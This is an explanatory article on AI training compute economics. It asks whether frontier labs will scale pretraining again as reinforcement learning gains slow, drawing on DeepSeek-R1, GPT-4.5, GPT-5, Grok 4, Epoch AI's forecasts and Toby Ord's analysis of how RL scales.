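# Will frontier AI labs return to larger pretraining runs as reinforcement learning yields less?

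## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and what a return to pretraining would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and for years by far the most expensive, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other data. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a reward. Until 2024, labs usually improved their models by making pretraining larger. From late 2024, the leading labs put much of their additional effort into RL and into having models reason for longer when used, and the pretraining of their flagship models grew more slowly.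 Whether they will return to larger pretraining runs once RL yields less depends partly on what the stages cost, and the answer can also depend on what counts as a return.

### One equation through pretraining, RL and use

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek-AI on one of the first openly described reasoning models, includes a problem that asks for the sum of an equation's real solutions. A special case of that equation is √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four real roots, but only x = 1 satisfies the original equation. The squaring introduced the other three, so a solver who adds all four roots without checking them gets 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

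During pretraining the network processes pages of algebra along with the rest of its training text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make the token that really came next more probable. The error measure, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that really came next. Nobody tells the network that squaring can create false roots, but some texts discard them, and the network predicts those texts better if it has learned to do the same. Given the equation, a base model continues it in the style of its training texts, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the wrong answer, 0.

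RL starts with a finished base model. DeepSeek's researchers gave theirs problems whose answers a program can check and sampled 16 attempts at each. For mathematics, a rule compared the final number with the known answer; for programming, test cases checked the code. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the equation end in the correct answer, 1. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.43), which gives +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. It then makes the successful sequences of tokens more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts had failed, the rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing from the equation. RL of this kind therefore needs a base model that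 already succeeds some of the time.

Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of generated text. Each step of DeepSeek's main experiment used 512 attempts at 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, this came to more than five million attempts. The length limit for each attempt rose to 65,536 tokens during the run. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

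After training, the parameters stay fixed, but extra compute can still improve the answers, which is called inference scaling. The model can reason for longer, for instance by putting each of the four roots back into the original equation before it answers. It can also make many attempts, with the most common result taken as the answer. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the correct answer wins the vote when the wrong answers are scattered, but loses when six attempts make the same mistake and answer 0. In DeepSeek's case, voting raised the AIME score further, to 86.7%. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and reported a similar pattern. o1 scored 74% on the AIME with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such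 training, scored 12%. By early 2026, inference scaling had become widespread among developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### What a pretraining run costs

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that analysts still use. When a token passes through a network with N parameters, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2N operations. Working out how to change every parameter costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

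C ≈ 6ND.

Producing a token for a user requires only the first pass, about 2N, and so the cost of serving a model rises with its size. (In mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only some of the parameters, N counts the parameters in use.)

For a fixed C, a lab can train a big model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and fitted the loss with the formula

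L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by a model being too small, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. At fixed compute, increasing N means reducing D, so the best split balances those two terms. The fitted exponents α and β are close to each other, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20, hardly changes as compute grows, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives.

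Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the compute-optimal model size grows with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 (√10) times the parameters and about 3.2 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections follow the same pattern over a larger range. A model of 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, while one of 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion tokens and about a hundred times the compute. One of their three methods of fitting the curve gives a slightly lower exponent for model size, so ten times the compute would call for 2.9 times the parameters instead of 3.2.

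They also tested the rule directly by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as the older Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional compute to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters for ten times the compute. Chinchilla's success overturned that advice, although the test compared only one pair of large runs.

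Labs often depart from the ratio on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to millions of users, even though it wastes some training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A lab can therefore multiply its pretraining compute by ten without releasing a model 3.2 times larger, so parameter counts alone are weak evidence of how much pretraining a model received.

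Pretraining has also had diminishing returns from the start. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11%, and the next cut of that size requires another tenfold increase. A claim that pretraining "has slowed" therefore has to mean that a tenfold increase now brings less improvement than it used to, or that labs stopped making tenfold increases.

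### GPT-4.5 and the allocation explanation

The claim became common around GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest model yet and an example of scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that the model would not "crush benchmarks". In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% and o3-mini scored 61.0%.

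Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported later in 2025 that many saw GPT-4.5's release as a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication he believed OpenAI rated the model below Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet at coding. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that the gains were what one would predict from an order of magnitude more compute.

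The two sides were comparing GPT-4.5 with different models. o3-mini had gone through RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not, so the gap between them mostly measures what RL can add. GPT-4o had no such RL either, and GPT-4.5 improved on it in every test in the table, including the AIME (from 9.3% to 36.7%). GPT-4.5 also beat o3-mini by 32.6% to 10.8% on SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI credited improvements in architecture and optimisation along with the extra compute and data, so even the comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of size. GPT-4.5 was still not a good purchase, because it was expensive to run and OpenAI said on the day of release that it might not keep offering it to developers.

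Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the clearest version of what can be called the allocation explanation, in which gains from pretraining slowed because the additional compute went to RL and inference, although larger pretraining runs would still have brought gains. Most earlier models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so when new RL methods arrived, labs could multiply post-training compute many times over at little cost and for large returns. At GPT-4.5's launch, Axios had instead reported that labs turned to reasoning because pretraining had begun to yield less. Both explanations predict what happened next, including the smaller training run that Epoch AI infers for GPT-5.

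### Three meanings of a return

A return to pretraining could mean an increase in the absolute amount of pretraining compute, in pretraining's share of training compute, or in its share of capability gains. These can move in different directions. In a hypothetical case where a lab's next model uses 5 times as much pretraining compute as its last one and 20 times as much RL compute, pretraining compute rises but its share of the total falls.

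| Compute (invented units) | Last model | Next model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90 | 450 | 5 times |
| RL | 10 | 200 | 20 times |
| Training compute | 100 | 650 | 6.5 times |
| Pretraining's share | 90% | 69% | down 21 points |

A lab's pretraining runs could grow much larger even as pretraining's share of its compute fell, so the lab would be returning to pretraining by the first measure and moving further away from it by the second. The share is harder to observe than the size of the runs because labs seldom publish their RL compute. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI had to allow for RL compute of anywhere from 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the base model.

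The share of the gains that came from pretraining is even harder to determine, because it depends on how models that nobody released would have scored. Suppose the last model scores 40 on a test and the next one scores 65, while the new base model with the old RL would have scored 46 and the old base model with the new RL would have scored 55. Pretraining accounts for 6 of the 25 points if the base model is upgraded before the RL, and 10 if it is upgraded after. The separate gains of 6 and 15 points add up to only 21 because better pretraining makes RL more productive in this example, and there is no neutral way to divide the remaining 4 points. Better data can also increase pretraining's contribution without additional compute.

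Epoch AI forecast that *training* compute would return to its earlier growth, and said in a footnote that either pretraining or RL could supply that growth. Transformer reported this as a forecast about *pretraining* compute. If RL supplied all the growth, Epoch AI's forecast would be correct but Transformer's version would be wrong.

### What to count

Training compute here means, as it does for Epoch AI, only the compute used in a model's final training run. That is a small part of what a lab spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research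 and development compute that year and another $1.8 billion on compute for serving users, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports of investor documents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports a much larger OpenAI commitment of about $50 billion of compute in 2026.

Experiments need their own column because a lab can double its research on pretraining without changing its final runs. The compute figure for the released model would then show no return to pretraining, though one might be under way. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 likely took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

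Synthetic data makes it hard to decide how much compute to attribute to a model. Suppose a lab trains a 1-trillion-parameter model at the compute-optimal ratio, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and doesn't release it. The model generates 2 trillion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lab then trains a smaller model on that text with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it commercially. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only its final run is counted, 3.4 × 10²⁵ if generating the text is included, and about 1.5 × 10²⁶, five times the first figure, if the large model's training is included too. But if the large model supplies text for four such products, adding its full training compute to each one counts the same run four times. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to include the larger model's training and leaves it open.

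Serving users competes with training for the same chips, and a lab with many users may put off a large run for that reason alone. In RL, generating millions of attempts to solve equations is the same physical work as answering users, but it counts as training because the results change the model.

A lab's budget shares differ from its compute shares because chips run further below their theoretical speed when generating text than when pretraining. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower efficiency for RL. If pretraining reaches 25% of peak speed and RL reaches 10%, a lab that splits its training budget equally between the two still performs 71% of its training operations in pretraining.

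## May to September 2025: the forecast that reinforcement learning would use up its spare compute

In the spring of 2025, RL compute was growing much faster than total training compute, but from such a small base that it added little to a lab's total. In May, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how long this could last in *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL compute is part of that total, it could not keep growing faster for long. He expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs perhaps within a year, and then to slow to the fourfold rate.

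### How far RL had to grow

The tenfold figure comes from a graph of AIME scores against compute in OpenAI's o3 announcement. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the graph showed. Josh You takes it to be RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph used about 1/10,000 as much as the final o3 and still scored around 25%. A model with that little compute for all its training, including pretraining, would have done very badly on the exam.

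The starting point was harder to estimate because OpenAI had not published its RL compute for either model. DeepSeek had disclosed more about R1, and from those details Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. Leading labs often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the original base model, and Microsoft used under 10²⁰ FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning, less than 0.01%. But both companies had first trained their models on worked reasoning produced by other labs' models, so these low figures are a poor guide to how much RL compute a lab needs without such data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,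 had written in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL and were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch AI concluded that RL compute was probably not many orders of magnitude below that of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If the largest runs grow fourfold in the same year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250. Starting from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, RL would close the gap of about 170-fold in 11 months. If the true gap was ten times larger or smaller, the date would move by five months. The forecast depends far more on the growth rate, which came from a single pair of models. Had RL compute grown tenfold a year, closing the same gap would have taken more than five years.

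The fourfold rate is an extrapolation too. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that training compute grows 4.1 times a year for notable models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A lab can expand its training runs faster than the chip supply for a while by buying a larger share of the chips or giving more of its own chips to one run, but it can't do either indefinitely. Growth in RL compute may therefore have to fall below fourfold a year.

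TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presented Epoch AI's analysis as a definite prediction. Epoch AI had written only that progress "may slow down", and it expected the next few increases in RL to bring large, rapid gains first. It also said that reasoning models might keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the progress so far.

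The May analysis did not predict what would happen to pretraining. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the same month, left open whether progress would slow substantially once RL had caught up with the available compute. It also left open whether the returns from pretraining were mostly gone, or whether they looked disappointing because the increases had been too small and GPT-4.5 had not gone through good RL.

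### What each tenfold step adds to the bill

Suppose a lab keeps pretraining at 100 units of compute and raises RL from 1 unit to 1,000 in tenfold steps. The last column of the table shows how long a training budget growing fourfold a year would take to cover each step.

| RL compute | Total | Added by the step | Growth of the total | Time needed at 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | | | |
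| 10 | 110 | 9 | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 200 | 90 | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 5.5 times | 15 months |

The first step adds very little to total compute. The second nearly doubles it, and the lab can almost keep up the pace of one step every four months. The third takes more than a year of budget growth. Cutting pretraining wouldn't help much, because eliminating it would free only 100 of the 900 units the third step needs. RL progress therefore slows rather suddenly, around the point where RL compute equals pretraining compute.

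Epoch AI made the same point in September 2025, writing that tripling post-training would soon be akin to tripling the entire compute budget. That slightly exaggerates the increase for a lab that spends equal compute on pretraining and RL. If each uses 100 units, tripling RL only doubles the total, from 200 to 400. The claim is accurate only once RL uses nearly all of the compute.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

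The September analysis started from a break in OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Epoch AI judged it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5. Its estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30% utilisation. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the old pattern, more than twice the top of that range.

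OpenAI wasn't alone in this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Yet the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fiftyfold over that period. The models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly the best.

Epoch AI's explanation starts from the old ratio of 100 to 1 between spending on pretraining and post-training. In its example, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million. Epoch AI argues that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Any lab would therefore scale up post-training first.

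The next step in the argument is that the new methods let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training matches the original $202 million model. The dollar amounts are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million and thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less.

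The tenfold saving comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models as a function of pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it had. Epoch ran a similar comparison on Anthropic's Claude models. Estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value around 10.

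Part of this gain comes from reasoning models thinking for longer when people use them, rather than from cheaper training. The Claude comparison attributes about half of the gain to longer thinking and half to reasoning training. If these are two equal factors, a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 from training multiplied by 3.2 from longer thinking. Longer thinking adds to the cost of answering every question, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. A lab that chooses the $22 million model over the $202 million one has therefore moved some of the cost from training to serving. The split is shaky because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

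The saving also depends on the task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks the researchers could compare, and it barely helped with creative writing or guessing the location of a photograph. On such tasks, reasoning would do little or nothing to make up for a tenfold cut in pretraining.

Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 could have given OpenAI the benefits of both a larger model and better post-training, but Epoch AI suggests that this would have taken too much time, experimentation and data. RL is slower and takes more compute on a bigger model because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. Under compute-optimal scaling, ten times the pretraining compute means about 3.2 times the parameters, so a fixed amount of RL compute produces less than a third as many attempts of the same length. The lab would also have had to repeat its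 experiments on the new model and collect enough high-quality problems for it. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic was ahead of it in coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So, in Epoch AI's account, it used a smaller model and scaled post-training as far as it could.

This account of OpenAI's motives is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference. Epoch AI also considers cheaper serving as a motive but is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, using the large model's outputs to train a small one.

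By the same reasoning, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It expected the constraints that had kept GPT-5 small to loosen as OpenAI learned to scale post-training productively. RL could no longer grow within a nearly constant budget, and Epoch AI thought the current growth could not last much more than a year. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was also projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. However, Epoch AI thought the return to the old trend might not last long.

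### Grok 4 and the difference between GPU-time and FLOP

By then xAI had already claimed to have used up the spare compute. Its launch announcement of 9 July, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's 200,000-GPU cluster. Read literally, the opening slide of the launch presentation showed that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and as much for pretraining as Grok 3 did. The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that, according to xAI, Grok 4 had received ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3.

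If all of that is right, xAI had just taken the step from 10 to 100 in the table. That would also help explain Musk's claim at the launch, reported by R&D World, that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. Going from 100 units of pretraining and 10 of RL to 100 of each less than doubles the total, from 110 to 200, so the second tenfold increase can only be in RL.

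It is less clear how much arithmetic xAI had added. In its announcement, xAI credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in compute efficiency, but does not specify whether the tenfold increase in RL includes that gain. The slide also almost certainly showed parity in GPU-time (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), which is different from parity in FLOP.

In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL the model has to write its attempts one token after another, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. One fetch can serve many attempts running in parallel, but the chips' arithmetic units are still idle much of the time. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, suggests that equal GPU-time would give about 4 FLOP of pretraining for every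 1 of RL. At that ratio, RL took half of Grok 4's chip time but only a fifth of its operations. As a rough check, xAI charged $3 per million tokens for reading a prompt, which resembles pretraining, and $15 per million for writing an answer, which resembles RL. But prices also reflect what customers will pay, so the fivefold difference is weak evidence about the hardware.

Labs have limited chips and time, so the limit on RL applies to GPU-time, and counting only FLOP overstates how much RL can grow. Grok 4's RL used 25 units of FLOP against 100 for pretraining, so it would have to quadruple to reach parity. At unchanged efficiency, that would raise the GPU-time of the whole training run from 200 units to 500. Nesov therefore warned, in a comment on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, that adding up the FLOP of both stages becomes misleading once RL takes a large part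 of the GPU-time. He also expected capability trends to change slope at that point, so that trends from earlier years would be largely uninformative and the new ones would become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

xAI, for its part, did not announce a turn back to pretraining. It said that it would go on scaling RL "to unprecedented levels".

### Where the next unit of compute goes

xAI's plan is compatible with Epoch AI's arithmetic, because the arithmetic limits how fast RL can grow and leaves open how a lab divides its next increase in compute. Take a lab at parity, with 100 units in each stage, whose training budget grows fourfold to 800. Suppose first, in line with Epoch AI's premise, that tripling RL and tripling pretraining are equally useful at any scale. An extra unit then brings more in whichever stage is smaller, since it is a larger fraction of that stage. The lab does best by keeping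 the two equal, at 400 each. Pretraining quadruples in absolute amount and its share stays at half.

Epoch AI wrote "at least as useful", however, so the effect of RL could be stronger. If tripling RL is twice as useful as tripling pretraining, the best split is about 267 units of pretraining and 533 of RL. Pretraining still grows 2.7 times, but its share falls to a third. If more pretraining brought no benefit, all 600 new units would go to RL. RL could then grow sevenfold that year by taking a larger share of the total, but it could not do so again because pretraining would have only an eighth of the budget left. If more RL no longer helped, pretraining would get the 600 units and rise to 700. A lab could also decide that no larger training run is worth the money and use the chips for experiments or for its customers.

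So the forecast about GPT-6 is a weak test of whether labs return to pretraining. Epoch AI's illustration includes a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If post-training rose a hundredfold and pretraining stayed the same, the new model would cost $220 million to train. That is more than the $202 million model that represented GPT-4.5, even though the new model would have only a tenth as much pretraining. A larger training total for GPT-6 Astra, which arrived in September 2026, could not by itself have shown that its pretraining run had grown.

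Epoch AI named several things that could make the forecast wrong. High-quality text for pretraining may run short, which would push compute towards RL. RL needs environments, meaning tasks and the software that runs and scores them, and labs may not be able to build enough varied ones. In that case RL could stall before it reached the compute limit, and chips would become available for pretraining sooner than forecast. It was also unclear how well reasoning training carries over to subjects where answers are less clear-cut than in mathematics and programming. If every increase in RL requires many side experiments, RL may not scale as far as the size of the final run implies.

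Both forecasts are hard to check because it is unclear how to measure RL compute. Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI counts the compute for its reasoning models, or whether the count should include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished examples of reasoning before RL begins. If a lab moved work from RL into this kind of fine-tuning, its RL would appear to have slowed even though its approach had not changed much.

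The largest gap in the forecast is evidence about the returns to RL compute. In May, Josh You knew of no research on how RL scales that was as rigorous as the work on pretraining. He relied on graphs from OpenAI and DeepSeek in which scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time RL compute is multiplied by the same factor. Those graphs cover mathematics, over the range in which RL still used little compute. After tenfold increases that took 9 and 90 more units of compute, the next takes 900. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, soon estimated that improvement to be far smaller than Epoch AI's premise implies.

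## September 2025 to February 2026: the dispute over how reinforcement learning and inference scale

Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that tripling RL compute improves a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Toby Ord's figures, from a series of essays he published from September 2025, imply that it helps only about a third as much. If he is right, scaling RL stops being worthwhile soon after it becomes expensive. Ord first argues that RL supplies little information, then uses the slopes of OpenAI's charts to estimate how much RL would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. He also argues that most of the benefit of reasoning training came from longer answers, which add to the cost every time someone uses the model.

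### One bit per attempt

Ord makes the information argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing about language would gain about 16 bits from seeing the next token. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Once it can also use the preceding text, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits, and he treats this as typical of most of a training run.

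In RL with automatic checking, the model writes a whole attempt before it receives any feedback, and learning whether the attempt was right provides at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version. Ord uses a round figure of 10,000 tokens for models of o1's generation, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, at least 30,000 times as much.

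The gap is wider for agents that work on long tasks. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, let o3 use about 16 million tokens of input and output on each task in one of its test suites. With that budget, o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt contains about a million tokens of output, so RL on these tasks would supply about a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which at 3 bits per token corresponds to attempts of roughly 330 to 330,000 tokens.

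One bit is also the best case, because a result that the model could have predicted carries less information. If it succeeds with probability p, an attempt supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 16 attempts yields 0.81 bits per attempt, and a problem that it solves once in a hundred yields 0.08. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the same question, treats this as a separate loss, writing bits per FLOP as samples per FLOP multiplied by bits per sample. Long attempts reduce the first factor, and problems that are much too hard or too easy reduce the second. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that writing tokens one at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than reading existing text. If equal chip time gives RL a quarter as many operations as pretraining,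 as Nesov suggested for Grok 4, a gap of 30,000 per operation becomes 120,000 per hour of chip time.

It is much less clear that the number of bits a model receives measures how much it learns. DeepSeek's main experiment used about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most two thirds of a megabyte of information, yet the model's AIME score rose about fivefold. A few bits can produce a large improvement if they select among methods that the base model already uses some of the time.

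Ord himself cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment may carry many bits and be worth almost nothing, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Labs can raise the limit above one bit by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

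He offers one check of his pretraining estimate, using GPT-4, which has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At some 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate of the information available. But the match depends on the number format. With 16 bits per parameter, the result would be about half as large, even though the model might have learned just as much.

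Ord's best guess is that RL nevertheless succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody at the lab had in mind, so models that scored better on one test tended to be better at untested tasks too. He expects this link to weaken as labs rely more on RL, with fewer surprising new abilities in each release. Mathematics and programming benchmarks can't test this prediction about breadth, because labs choose those subjects for RL.

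The information argument also does not by itself show that RL *scales* badly. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach any given score. On a logarithmic compute axis, its curve sits four orders of magnitude further to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points as it does in pretraining. The curve is flatter only if that multiple grows during training.

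A reader of Ord's later essay on RL scaling raised this objection, and Ord agreed that the theory did not quite fit the data. He suggested that longer attempts could partly explain the mismatch. In DeepSeek's training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, their slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. A lab could reduce this effect by controlling the length of the attempts.

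### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the two graphs OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots AIME scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the compute used for each answer. Both cover about a hundredfold range of compute on a logarithmic axis. The score rises from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times the RL compute.

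Ord reads the RL slope as half the inference slope. On that reading, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so multiplying inference compute by k gives the same gain as multiplying RL compute by k². Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute, and ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as about 3.2 times the inference compute.

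The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per order, so 60 points would take 3.6 orders, a factor of about 4,300. A second chart, from the launch of o3, shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same 60-point gain. Neither result contradicts Ord's rule of thumb, but the factor depends exponentially on the slope, so a small error in reading the slope from a chart produces a large error in the factor.

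The evidence for the inference slope is broader than the evidence for the RL slope. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows almost the same inference slope on a practice version of the AIME, and several OpenAI models show a similar one on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve more slowly. His evidence for the RL slope consists of training curves from one company on one family of mathematics exams. He argues that other leading labs can't be scaling RL much better, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But a lab could match OpenAI's scores with less RL compute without outsiders knowing.

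To confirm the rule, Ord compares finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, so o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it does. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which Ord says would fit GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL as o3. But OpenAI has not published that figure, and if it is inferred from the rule, the GPT-5 comparison can't also be evidence for the rule. The comparison between o1 and o3 is better evidence, although other improvements may also have made o3 more efficient, in which case RL contributed less than Ord assumes.

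OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs. The paper version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025, reproduces another version of the graphs with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold ranges, but the absolute amounts are still unknown. It is also unclear whether o1's answers grew longer during the training shown in the RL graph, as DeepSeek's did. If they did, the RL curve includes some of the benefit of longer thinking, and the two slopes don't measure separate effects.

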